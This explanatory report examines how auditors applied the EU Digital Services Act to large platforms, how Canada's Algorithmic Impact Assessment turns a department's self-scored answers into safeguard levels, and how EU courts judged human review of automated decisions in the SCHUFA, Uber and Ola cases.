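Nineteen services published audits in the first round, at the end of 2024. Three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, KPMG and Deloitte, carried out 17 of them. For *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel read most of the reports and found almost no explanation of what the DSA's vaguer terms require, despite expecting the auditors to provide one.

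In its audit of Facebook, EY copied the text of each article into the space for "audit criteria" and added "management's definition" of a vague term where Meta had supplied one. The DSA requires platforms to handle users' complaints about moderation decisions in a timely manner, and Meta defined "timely" as within 72 hours. Platforms must also suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook sets the threshold at seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user regionally for 24 hours. Holznagel finds this threshold surprisingly friendly to offenders. Platforms must also process reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise in illegal content, without undue delay, but Meta had not defined "undue delay".

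This approach follows from EY's contract with Meta, in which EY undertook to give no "opinions of legal interpretation". EY's report makes Meta responsible for defining ambiguous terms. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) divides the work between auditor and platform in the same way. This division has some merit, because the Commission and the courts interpret the law, and results would be hard to compare if each auditor chose its own number of hours.

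Holznagel objects that auditors who adopt a platform's reading of the law assess compliance with that reading, while Article 37 requires them to assess compliance with the DSA. On this view, the regulation's phrase "on the basis of" lets auditors use the platform's metrics but not its legal interpretation. Holznagel accepts that more active auditors would sometimes contradict each other, as lower courts do, but sees this as an advantage because their disagreements could lead to a shared understanding.

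The regulation supports the auditors more than Holznagel allows. The European Commission writes in the preamble that if a platform meets its own benchmarks but the auditor has remarks about them, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". An auditor who thinks 72 hours is too long could therefore pass Facebook and add a remark. But EY did not use that option. Holznagel found no place in the Facebook report where EY called any of Meta's definitions inadequate.

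This can hide problems. Facebook and Instagram must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, and campaign groups complained that a user's choice of that feed does not last. EY did not mention the problem. It audited against the text of Article 38 and had not worked out whether the article requires the choice to be effective in practice.

FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, did a little better. To judge whether X's terms of service were in clear and plain language, it ran readability tests against a stated benchmark and concluded that a 12- or 13-year-old with average reading comprehension could understand them. FTI didn't always explain its criteria either, but this example suggests that auditors can turn the DSA's vague terms into measurable criteria without waiting for a court to interpret them.

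### How auditors tested recommender systems

In its report on YouTube, EY declined to give any "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", on the grounds that algorithms may not always work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn have similar passages. Holznagel calls this a white flag, since the possibility that an algorithm malfunctions is a reason to examine it.

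Despite the disclaimer, EY examined YouTube's algorithms as far as it thought necessary for particular duties. When it audited the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, EY inspected the recommender's documentation and code and found that the main parameters matched YouTube's public description. This check goes further than reading a policy, and it is useful to anyone who relies on that description. But it does not show how the system affects people, for instance whether a teenager who watches one video about dieting soon sees little else.

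EY also inspected YouTube's scoring criteria and thresholds for each risk, and YouTube's documented reasons for them. Holznagel could not tell from the report whether EY questioned those criteria or formed its own view of the risks, and suspects it did neither.

KPMG gave no conclusion on how well TikTok had assessed and reduced its systemic risks, because the Commission was investigating. It did not skip the narrower duties to disclose the parameters of TikTok's recommender and offer a feed not based on profiling. EY reviewed YouTube's paperwork on the risks from its recommender, while KPMG left the equivalent question about TikTok open. In November 2026 the EU intervened over TikTok's feed itself, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

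Albert reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found the same preference for procedure almost everywhere. For example, the DSA requires a new risk assessment before a platform launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search all recommended clearer internal policies on when to do one. None of them suggested that a particular feature should have had an assessment, which would have required them to decide what counts as critical.

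Auditors tested even simple features only lightly. To check whether Facebook sends confirmations to people who report illegal content, EY says it inspected "a submission" and found that a confirmation went out automatically. One example may be enough if the process is fully automatic, but EY did not say whether it had tried different devices, kinds of report or dummy accounts. Under an earlier German law on social networks, by contrast, testers submitted a substantial number of reports and watched how the platforms handled them.

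Auditors could argue that the regulation requires them to test algorithms directly only when they have reasonable doubts. Holznagel replies that researchers, journalists and whistleblowers have produced so much evidence about recommender systems that it is hard to see how an auditor could have no doubts. His reply is persuasive, especially because the regulation's list of grounds for doubt is open-ended and its testing requirements are only a minimum. Still, the auditor decides whether it has doubts, and an auditor that has agreed not to interpret the law has little reason to look for them.

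ChatGPT's auditor will have similar discretion. In the preamble, the Commission tells auditors of applications built on large language models to look first at the provider's own controls and choose tests based on how robust those controls are.

### No conclusions during investigations

In the first round of audits, EY issued disclaimers of opinion, meaning it reached no conclusion, on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG did the same on six of TikTok's. Facebook's 14 include the systems for reporting illegal content, the ban on manipulative design, the protection of minors, and the main duties on systemic risk. Both auditors gave the same reason for every disclaimer. They could not obtain enough evidence to reach a conclusion because the Commission was investigating and might have significant evidence that the auditors had not seen.

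EY, KPMG, Deloitte and BDO all belong to the European Contact Group, a trade group whose position paper advises auditors in many cases to withhold a conclusion on a duty that the Commission is already investigating. Albert attributes this advice to fear of liability, because an auditor who gives a clear opinion could face legal or professional trouble if the Commission later contradicts it.

Holznagel argues that nothing in Article 37 allows auditors to skip these duties, and considers three possible defences. Confidentiality might justify removing passages from the public version, but not skipping the work. A platform's refusal to cooperate could excuse an auditor, but EY wrote that Meta had cooperated fully. The right not to incriminate oneself gives companies only limited protection, mainly against having information used to punish them, and no auditor had invoked it.

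The regulation supports the auditors in one respect, since it allows an audit to end without a conclusion when the auditor cannot obtain reasonable assurance. The dispute is about whether an investigation makes that assurance impossible. The auditors' argument would justify withholding a conclusion in any audit, since a regulator may always know something that an auditor does not. An auditor with access to the platform's staff, data and systems can still judge the evidence it has. An investigation is also a warning sign, and elsewhere in the regulation warning signs lead to more testing.

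The most disputed duties can go a long time without an audit conclusion. EY published no conclusion on Facebook's reporting system, and two years later, in December 2026, Euronews published *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026).

### X and its two auditors

The Commission opened formal proceedings against X in December 2023, partly over its management of systemic risks. FTI, which does not follow the accounting firms' policy, audited X between March and August 2024 and reached conclusions on its systemic-risk duties despite the proceedings.

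FTI criticized X on many points in its audit report, which X published as *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024). X appeared to enforce its rules differently for accounts that were verified or had many followers. FTI could not gather enough evidence to tell whether X handled reports of illegal content in a timely and objective way. X had stated that its reporting tool was available only inside the EU, but FTI tested it and found that it worked worldwide. This was not a violation, but FTI would have missed it if it had relied on X's statement.

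The most serious findings concerned the assessment and mitigation of risks under Articles 34 and 35. According to Albert, FTI was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions under these articles. FTI found that X had not properly analysed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from data but never produced it. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X had counted this policy only as a safeguard, but FTI expected it to consider also that leaving the posts up could increase the risks.

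FTI's audit also had weaknesses. FTI defined reasonable assurance as a level of comfort "considered adequate given the likely benefits achieved", which is looser than the high level of confidence the regulation requires. Albert points out that even FTI's findings mostly concern procedure, so X could have answered many of them with better documentation. Holznagel acknowledges that X may have received worse results than other platforms partly because it complied less.

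X replied in its *TIUC DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2024), where it reported fixing at least one small fault, an error in a form for public authorities. But it refused to act on the recommendations about systemic risk, citing the Commission's investigation, uncertainty about what the two articles require, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. A company might reasonably hesitate to rebuild its procedures around one auditor's interpretation, but that doesn't explain why X could not hand over an assessment it said it had already done.

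For the second round, X replaced FTI, which had reached negative conclusions, with BDO, a member of the group whose policy was to withhold such conclusions. Of the other original 19 services, only AliExpress changed auditors. Changing auditors is not suspicious in itself, and some EU audit laws require it periodically.

BDO withheld its conclusions on ten duties under investigation, including those on which FTI had reached negative conclusions. Like EY, it argued that it could not identify all the risks or design adequate tests without knowing the reasons for the Commission's proceedings. BDO reached positive conclusions, with or without comments, on 51 other duties. For another 14, X had reported no relevant events during the period, so BDO checked only the design of X's procedures and not whether they worked. Three of these 14 duties cover suspending people who frequently post illegal content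 or submit unfounded reports, and X had apparently recorded no such case in ten months.

BDO's overall opinion was "negative", although it had not found X in breach of anything. It wrote that without the ten gaps the opinion would have been "positive with comments". BDO quotes the regulation's rule that an overall negative opinion requires at least one negative conclusion, but it had reached none. In the same round, EY issued no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram because of the number of investigations. The two auditors thus handled similar circumstances differently, and a reader who compared only their overall opinions would misunderstand both.

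On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, partly because X's advertisement archive lacked essential data and was hard to access. A few months earlier, BDO had declined to reach a conclusion on ten subjects, including the archive. The Commission's investigation of X's risk management was still open when Albert wrote about the case, and the only audit findings on X's risk management were ones X had refused to act on.

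### Whether the better results mean better compliance

KPMG calculates that positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% of the total between the first two rounds, while positive conclusions with comments fell from 17% to 15% and negative ones from 11% to 6%. KPMG describes this as steady improvement, but it audits TikTok under this regime and so has an interest in the regime appearing to work. The share of overall opinions that were negative hardly changed, from 84% to 83%, because a platform that fails even one duty gets a negative overall opinion.

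The average also hides large movements in both directions.

| Duty | Negative conclusions, first round | Negative conclusions, second round |
|---|---|---|
| All duties together | 11% | 6% |
| Telling people who report illegal content what the platform decided | 15% | 43% |
| Processing those reports in a timely and objective way | 36% | 14% |
| Giving users reasons for restricting their content | 26% | 5% |
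| Telling users the outcome of a complaint | 15% | 24% |
| Giving priority to reports from trusted flaggers | 0% | 23% |
| Offering a recommender that does not use profiling | 22% | 0% |

Some of the improvement is probably real. Many early failures were problems a company can fix within a year, such as missing summaries of its terms or poor records in its compliance department. Negative conclusions also nearly tripled for the duty to tell people what had happened to their reports, so the auditors did not become more lenient on every duty.

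But the calculation leaves out the conclusions that auditors withheld. The three shares add up to 100% in both years, even though KPMG's figures for individual services show that auditors could not conclude on as many as 20% of the duties. Suppose an auditor examines 50 duties and finds the platform in breach of ten, so 20% of its conclusions are negative. If the Commission then investigates those ten and the auditor withholds its conclusions on them the next year, the negative share drops to zero although the platform has changed nothing. The same happened to FTI's negative conclusions on X's risk management.

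The group of services also changed, from 19 in the first round of KPMG's comparison to 23 in the second. Temu and XNXX, which were due to report for the first time, had published nothing by December 2025. Results for single services can also mislead. Wikipedia went from having no negative conclusions to having the highest share of them of any service, but its auditor judged whole articles of the DSA, and KPMG counted each judgment once for every duty in the article.

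Some audit criteria also seem soft, most clearly those for recommender systems. The share of negative conclusions on the various recommender duties fell from between 13% and 25% in the first round to zero in the second. Yet KPMG reports that many platforms still give too little detail about how their systems weight the different parameters. The DSA requires them to explain the parameters' relative importance, so this looks like incomplete compliance. The Commission wrote in its preamble that the comments in a "positive with comments" conclusion should not concern compliance itself. An auditor could reply that the platform had disclosed enough and that more detail would merely be an improvement, but nobody can check this without a criterion for how much detail is enough.

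KPMG's figures are therefore reasonable evidence of progress on duties that an auditor can check directly, such as publishing a contact point. They are weak evidence about systemic risk, because auditors could not reach a conclusion for 18% of the services on the main duty to assess risks, and the remaining results depend heavily on criteria the platforms supplied.

### The third round

Many of the services published their third audits in November 2026, but some reports were still missing at the start of December. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the main themes but does not count the conclusions, so KPMG's comparison does not yet extend to a third year.

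The clearest change is in the protection of minors, which most companies now compare with guidelines that the Commission published in July 2025. Under these non-binding guidelines, for example, a platform may not simply accept the age that users declare and should verify ages for high-risk content. The guidelines give auditors a detailed criterion that does not come from the platform, which they lacked for words such as "timely". The Commission could write similar guidelines for other duties. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act audits* explains that the third round also brought the EU's code of conduct on disinformation into the audits. Auditors now check the code's commitments for the platforms that signed it.

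A platform may not act on an audit's result even when the auditor applies an outside criterion. Pornhub, unlike X, kept the auditor that had criticised it, FTI, but again refused to introduce age verification across its site. It argued that age verification would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that reasoning and found the company non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year in a row.

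The companies discuss generative AI in their assessments of many different harms. TikTok reported that it had labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, about 70% of them automatically, but it was unclear whether this covered all the synthetic content on the platform. The Commission is investigating whether X's chatbot, Grok, generated sexually explicit images of people without their consent. X acknowledged in its risk assessment that AI features can make such images cheaper to produce, but it discussed them mostly as material that people create elsewhere and post on X. FTI found a similar fault in 2024, when X had considered only one side of its own policy. An auditor who follows the accounting firms' policy would probably withhold a conclusion on the matter until the investigation ends.

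## Canada's scoring questionnaire for government decision systems

Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire to decide which safeguards its own decision software needs. A department answers 106 questions about a system, and the resulting score determines, among other things, whether an expert must review the system and whether a person must make the final decision. The score has fixed consequences, unlike New York's impact ratio, but the department that wants to use the system supplies the answers.

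The rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Treasury Board is a cabinet committee, and its Secretariat (TBS) maintains the questionnaire and oversees compliance. The directive is an internal government policy, not a statute. In the legal analysis *Directive*, Mabkhout notes that such instruments guide officials' discretion but are not truly legally binding.

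New systems have had to comply since April 2020. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the latest amendments, made in June 2025, strengthen transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed risk-management framework for Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the compliance deadline for existing systems.

### Which systems the directive covers

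The directive applies to software that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Unlike in New York, the weight given to the software's output does not matter. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a program that only summarises a file for the officer who decides is in scope, whether or not it uses AI. A program that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation requires it is out of scope, since applying that rule takes no judgment.

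The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency or the Canadian Armed Forces. It exempts national security systems, although the Treasury Board Secretariat asks departments to comply as far as security allows. Systems from before April 2020 are also exempt unless a department has significantly modified them. The directive applies to pilots that affect real clients, but not to laboratory experiments. A department that cannot meet a requirement may ask a government review board for an exception.

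Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) has used Chinook, a tool that condenses visa files for officers, since 2018. According to *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), lawyers complained that refusals had become generic, and IRCC replied that Chinook is an Excel tool and not AI. Being an Excel tool would not take Chinook out of scope, but its age would, unless IRCC has significantly modified it since 2020.

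### How the answers become an impact level

The questionnaire is called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the May 2026 version, in which 65 questions measure risk and 41 measure mitigation, meaning what the department has done about the risk.

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
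| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact on people and the environment | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

Mitigation affects the result only if it reaches 80% of the maximum, which takes 62 of the 77 points. The department then deducts 15% from the raw impact score:

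current score = raw impact score, if mitigation is below 80%

current score = 0.85 × raw impact score, if mitigation is 80% or more

The current score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%.

The weights allow data to contribute more points than impact. A system with the maximum score for both the type of decision and its impact, and zero on everything else, would have 60 points, or 36%, which puts it in Level II. A grave effect on people therefore does not by itself lead to the strictest duties, although no real system would score zero on everything else.

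TBS also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they do not know an answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But it is lenient for risk questions, because a department that has not looked into a risk gets a lower score than one that has found it.

### What each level requires

The table below lists the main duties in the April 2023 version of the directive. In May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still included peer review and human involvement among the duties that increase with the impact level.

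| Level | Expert reviewers | Notice to the public | Human involvement | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | None | None | Software may decide alone | No special approval |
| II | At least one | Plain-language notice | Software may decide alone | No special approval |
| III | At least one | Notice and published documentation | A person must make the final decision | The department's deputy head |
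| IV | At least two | Notice and published documentation | A person must make the final decision | The Treasury Board |

The duty to explain decisions also increases with the level. At the bottom of the scale, the department publishes a general explanation of common results. Higher up, it must give each client it refuses a plain-language explanation of the decision. Training requirements for staff rise from none at Level I to recurring courses at Level IV, with a check that staff have completed them.

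Before launching any system in scope, whatever its score, the department must set up tests for unintended bias in the system's data and model. It must also monitor the results, consult its lawyers and tell clients how to challenge a decision.

### An example near a threshold

Suppose a department builds software to decide applications for a housing grant. The department's answers to the questionnaire add up to 84 risk points and 61 mitigation points. The mitigation score is just under 80% of the maximum, so the risk score is not reduced. It stays at 84, or 49.7%, which puts the system at Level II. At that level, the software is allowed to refuse a family's application without a person reviewing it.

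A lawyer in the department then notices that a refused family cannot easily reapply, so the answer about reversibility was too optimistic. In this example, the correct answer adds three points and moves the system to Level III, where a person has to make every final decision. In response, the project team documents one more consultation, which earns one mitigation point.

| Stage | Raw impact score | Mitigation score | Current score | Percentage | Level | Who may make the final decision |
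|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 84 | 61 | 84 | 49.7% | II | Software |
| Reversibility corrected | 87 | 61 | 87 | 51.5% | III | A person |
| One more consultation | 87 | 62 | 74 | 43.8% | II | Software |

The last point removes 13 points of risk because the discount is all or nothing. Any system with a raw score between 87 and 99 can drop from Level III to Level II in this way, and lose the human final decision with it. A discount for real precautions is reasonable, but some mitigation points reward things the directive requires anyway, such as a process for challenging decisions. A consultation also does little for a family that the software wrongly refuses. (A human final decision may not help that family either, if the official simply follows the software.)

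Departments can anticipate their results. An older online version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* displays a running score and invites users to repeat the assessment as often as they need. This helps a team plan its safeguards early, but it also makes it easy to see where one more point would change the result.

### Who checks the answers

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the program is responsible for the assessment. The department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, when it must publish the final results in English and French on the government's open data portal. It must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. TBS helps departments answer the questions. Departments have to provide documentary evidence for their answers only on request.

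Peer review, which starts at Level II, is the first routine check by someone outside the project. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lets the department choose the reviewer from other government bodies, universities, civil society organisations, private vendors or an advisory board specified by TBS. A reviewer needs five years of relevant experience, although the department may accept a mix of education and experience instead. The reviewer must disclose conflicts of interest, which can include payment for the review, and the department decides whether it can manage them. The guide recommends choosing someone from outside the department and avoiding having two departments review each other.

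Reviewers first compare the department's answers with the available information and confirm the impact level. If they find a discrepancy that would require a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with it. They then examine the data, fairness, privacy, security and the model, but do not have to reproduce the system's outputs. The department publishes the full report or a plain-language summary before launch. It may reject the recommendations if it gives reasons, and the guide only encourages it to publish its response.

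This is a more serious check than the directive's short wording suggests, and a good reviewer could catch the mistake about reversibility. The reviewer's independence depends on whom the department chooses. A private firm under contract would score 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, like the auditors in New York and under the DSA. Another federal body is harder to place, because it belongs to the same government as the department but does not report to it. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for its visitor-record system comes with an executive summary of a review by one such body, Shared Services Canada.

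Level I systems get no peer review, so nobody outside the department routinely checks the answers that put them at that level. One such system helps manage employment insurance files. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) report in *Bureaucratic Silences* that it looks for cases where recalculating a claim would change nothing. It has 30 risk points, about 18% of the current maximum, and 29 mitigation points in the Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. The form accordingly lists "None" for peer review and for notice. Officers go ahead with the recalculation if a client asks about a file, but a client who receives no notice has less reason to ask.

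### From answers to safeguards in visa triage

IRCC's assessment of its software for visitor visas shows what the public can learn from a completed form. The software sorts applications from outside Canada by complexity. According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, the software automatically approves the eligibility of routine applications, and an officer then checks whether the person is admissible and makes the final decision. When IRCC extended the software to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada, it said that the software never refuses an application or recommends refusal (IRCC, 2022).

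Das and colleagues found that IRCC rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", reasoning that the software only sorts files and approves eligibility, in line with the law. The total score put the system at Level II, which requires one peer review and a public notice but does not require a human to make the final decision. Having an officer make that decision is therefore IRCC's own choice, and it supports the case for a modest impact. IRCC could drop this step, but doing so would change how the system works and so require a new assessment.

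Officers do not see the sorting rules or the software's analysis, which should reduce automation bias. Some bias may remain, because when IRCC asks an officer to assess eligibility, the officer can presumably infer that the software did not approve it.

The form also lists bias tests, data-quality procedures, audit trails, logs of overrides, and consultations with academics, immigration lawyers and the federal privacy commissioner's office. Many of the supporting documents are not public, and only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer. A reader can learn that IRCC has a process for bias testing but often cannot find out what the tests found.

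The National Research Council, a federal research body, carried out the peer review. It called the approach "excellent, simple and clear", endorsed retraining the models every three months and suggested trying more complex ones. IRCC kept its decision trees, which sort applications through a sequence of simple rules, because they are easier to explain. This was a real technical review, but it dates from 2018, a year before the directive. IRCC acknowledges on its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page that the review does not cover everything in the directive. The reviewers also could not have checked the answers that IRCC published in January 2022.

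Das and colleagues compared the form with more than 3,200 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration, about 5% of which concerned this kind of visa. Applicants tried to work out why officers had refused them and how long they would wait. One wanted a parent's help around the birth of a child. The researchers argue that IRCC's answer, "little to no impact", leaves out the harm that waiting does to people. The posts are not a representative sample and do not show that the software caused any delay or refusal. But they do point to an effect missing from IRCC's answer, because software that speeds up routine files may also influence how long other applicants wait.

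### What is known about compliance

The number of published assessments is hard to interpret without the number of systems that need one, and the available figures are not comparable. IRCC had published seven assessments by December 2023, according to its reply to a parliamentary question, *CIMM* (2023). For the whole government, the best list of systems is the AI Register, which the Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) presented as a step towards public trust. Das and colleagues counted 409 systems from 42 organisations in the register, of which about 160 (39%) were in production.

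Dividing the number of published assessments by 160 would not give a compliance rate. The researchers classify 86% of the registered systems as internal tools, and many of those, such as search and translation software, probably make no administrative decisions. The register also includes an anomaly detector at the Canada Revenue Agency, which the directive does not cover, and it may omit systems that the directive does cover. TBS compiled it from existing sources, including published assessments and answers to parliamentary questions, so it could easily miss a system that no department had assessed and nobody had asked about. The entry fields that Das and colleagues describe do not include a system's impact level or whether the directive applies to it.

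A better register could settle part of this. The Government of Canada's *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* sets an end-of-2026 deadline for a second version and reported "substantial progress" in June. The new version is meant to cover quality assurance and the steps taken against bias. If it also linked each system to its assessment, or explained why none was needed, outsiders could count the missing assessments.

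### Self-scoring and the government's reply

The main advantage of the Canadian method is that a department knows its duties before it builds anything. A team that expects Level III can budget for officials to make the final decisions, and a team near a threshold can redesign the system to reduce its risks. Publishing the assessments also helps outsiders. An immigration lawyer interviewed for a World Privacy Forum report uses them to understand decisions about clients, according to an account of the report published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

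The score is only as reliable as the department's answers. The department knows the formula in advance and has an interest in a low score, because each higher level adds work and delay. Critics raised this kind of concern during the directive's third review, in 2022. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recorded calls for stronger oversight, better assessments and a study of whether the existing requirements work.

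The government replied in the *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS). It promised to update published assessments periodically, provide guidance on monitoring, and check compliance through the Management Accountability Framework, its general system for evaluating how departments are run. The directive now requires the updates, and the January 2025 peer review guide tells reviewers to validate the answers. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reports that the TBS team in charge calls the assessment a work in progress.

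Validation by peer reviewers is the strongest part of this reply, though it does not apply to Level I systems. The promised compliance check concerns the directive's transparency provisions, so it could expose a department that publishes no assessment, but a published assessment with a wrong answer could still pass. The directive sets no fixed penalty for either failure. The Treasury Board can choose whatever measure it considers appropriate under the Financial Administration Act.

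## When a human reviewer counts under data protection law

In Canada, a department must add a human decision-maker as a safeguard when its system scores high enough. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), human involvement also determines whether Article 22, the strictest rule on automated decisions, applies. Courts and regulators have therefore had to decide how much a reviewer must do before a decision no longer counts as automated.

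### Article 22 and the incentive it creates

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, interprets the article as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

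There are three exceptions. A company may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. The company must also tell people that it makes such decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved".

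All of these duties apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Suppose an online lender's software refuses 1,000 applications a week. If nobody reviews the refusals, the lender needs an exception, must explain the logic and must have staff ready to reconsider them. If the lender pays one employee to click "confirm" on every refusal, and the click counts as human involvement, those duties no longer apply. The applicant is then worse off than with no reviewer, because Article 22 guarantees human intervention only when no human took part in the original decision.

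Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a legal report for London's local authorities, explains that human review has two functions in this law. It can take a decision outside the rule, and it is also one of the safeguards the rule requires. To exempt a decision, the review must happen before the decision takes effect, while the safeguard usually involves someone reconsidering the decision after a complaint.

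European regulators state in joint guidelines that a decision is not solely automated if a person reviews it and takes other factors into account (quoted in Dutch on Zwenneblog, a Leiden University law blog, 2022). Purely symbolic involvement does not count. The guidelines are not binding, and they do not explain how to prove that a review was more than symbolic.

### SCHUFA and the score that counts as a decision

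SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After it supplied negative information about a woman known in the case as OQ, a lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only informed its business partners and that they made the decisions.

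The data protection authority in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that Article 22 applies if there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include a credit score, and nobody disputed that software had calculated it. Whether the score significantly affected OQ depended on how lenders used it. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and the CJEU held that a score is itself an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. SCHUFA, which had calculated the score, therefore needed one of Article 22's exceptions, and the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court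 to check whether German law provided one.

The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates it.

The judgment contains almost no evidence about the bank's staff. It does not describe what a loan officer read, how long a review took or whether anyone ever rejected a score. The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how closely lenders follow the scores, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out. A bank employee who always follows the score cannot help SCHUFA's case, because that behaviour is evidence of strong reliance.

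This test sets no threshold for "strongly". A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores clearly draws strongly on the scores, but it is uncertain whether a bank that refuses 70 does. New York's hiring law has a clearer threshold, which is whether a score outweighs every other criterion, but employers can get around it by adjusting the weights. The CJEU's test is harder to evade but also harder to apply. It may also fail to distinguish a careful loan officer who agrees with an accurate score from a careless one, because both may refuse the same 97 people.

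The ruling has nevertheless affected organisations beyond SCHUFA. In the Netherlands, it led the state secretaries for finance to question whether the tax authority's profiling was lawful. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists later disputes over credit scores under Article 22, including one in which a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

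### What the reviewers at Uber and Ola had done

In SCHUFA, the human reviewers worked for a different company from the one that produced the credit score. Uber employed its own reviewers, and two Dutch courts disagreed about whether their work counted as human review under data protection law.

The case involved four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber used software to detect suspicious behaviour, but it told the Amsterdam District Court that a specialised team investigated each alert under internal protocols and that two members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In 2021 the court accepted this as proof of "meaningful human intervention" and rejected the drivers' claim, according to the law firm De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making*.

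The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion in April 2023. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the Uber judgment reports that the drivers had no personal contact with Uber and no chance to give their side. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated every case manually, but it did not show that this was much more than a "purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted and talked to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent.

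The appeal judges therefore rejected Uber's argument that it had a "human in the loop", as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) records. Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, likewise reports that the court considered the decisions solely automated. (WageIndicator's summary ends by stating the opposite, which contradicts its own account of the court's reasoning.)

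The two courts heard about the same procedure but required different proof. The district court accepted a description of how reviews were supposed to work, while the appeal court wanted evidence of what the reviewers had done. The appeal court's approach fits the GDPR better, because the regulation requires companies to demonstrate that they comply. This approach disadvantages a company that reviews cases carefully but keeps poor records. However, only the company can keep those records, and a driver cannot show what happened in an office in Kraków.

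The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data behind the deactivations, in a form that let them check whether it was accurate and lawfully used. It rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold everything. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not complied in two drivers' cases. Penalties of €4,000 a day had by then reached €584,000, according to WageIndicator's *October 2023* (2023).

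The Court of Appeal decided a case against Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, on the same day. Drivers in the United Kingdom had asked Ola for their data, including a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and information on how it allocated rides. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the judgment describes no equivalent of Uber's risk team. The court again required human supervision to be meaningful rather than token. It ordered Ola to give drivers information complete enough to understand or challenge a decision. In the Uber and Ola cases, the court also treated assigning rides, calculating prices and rating drivers as automated decisions.

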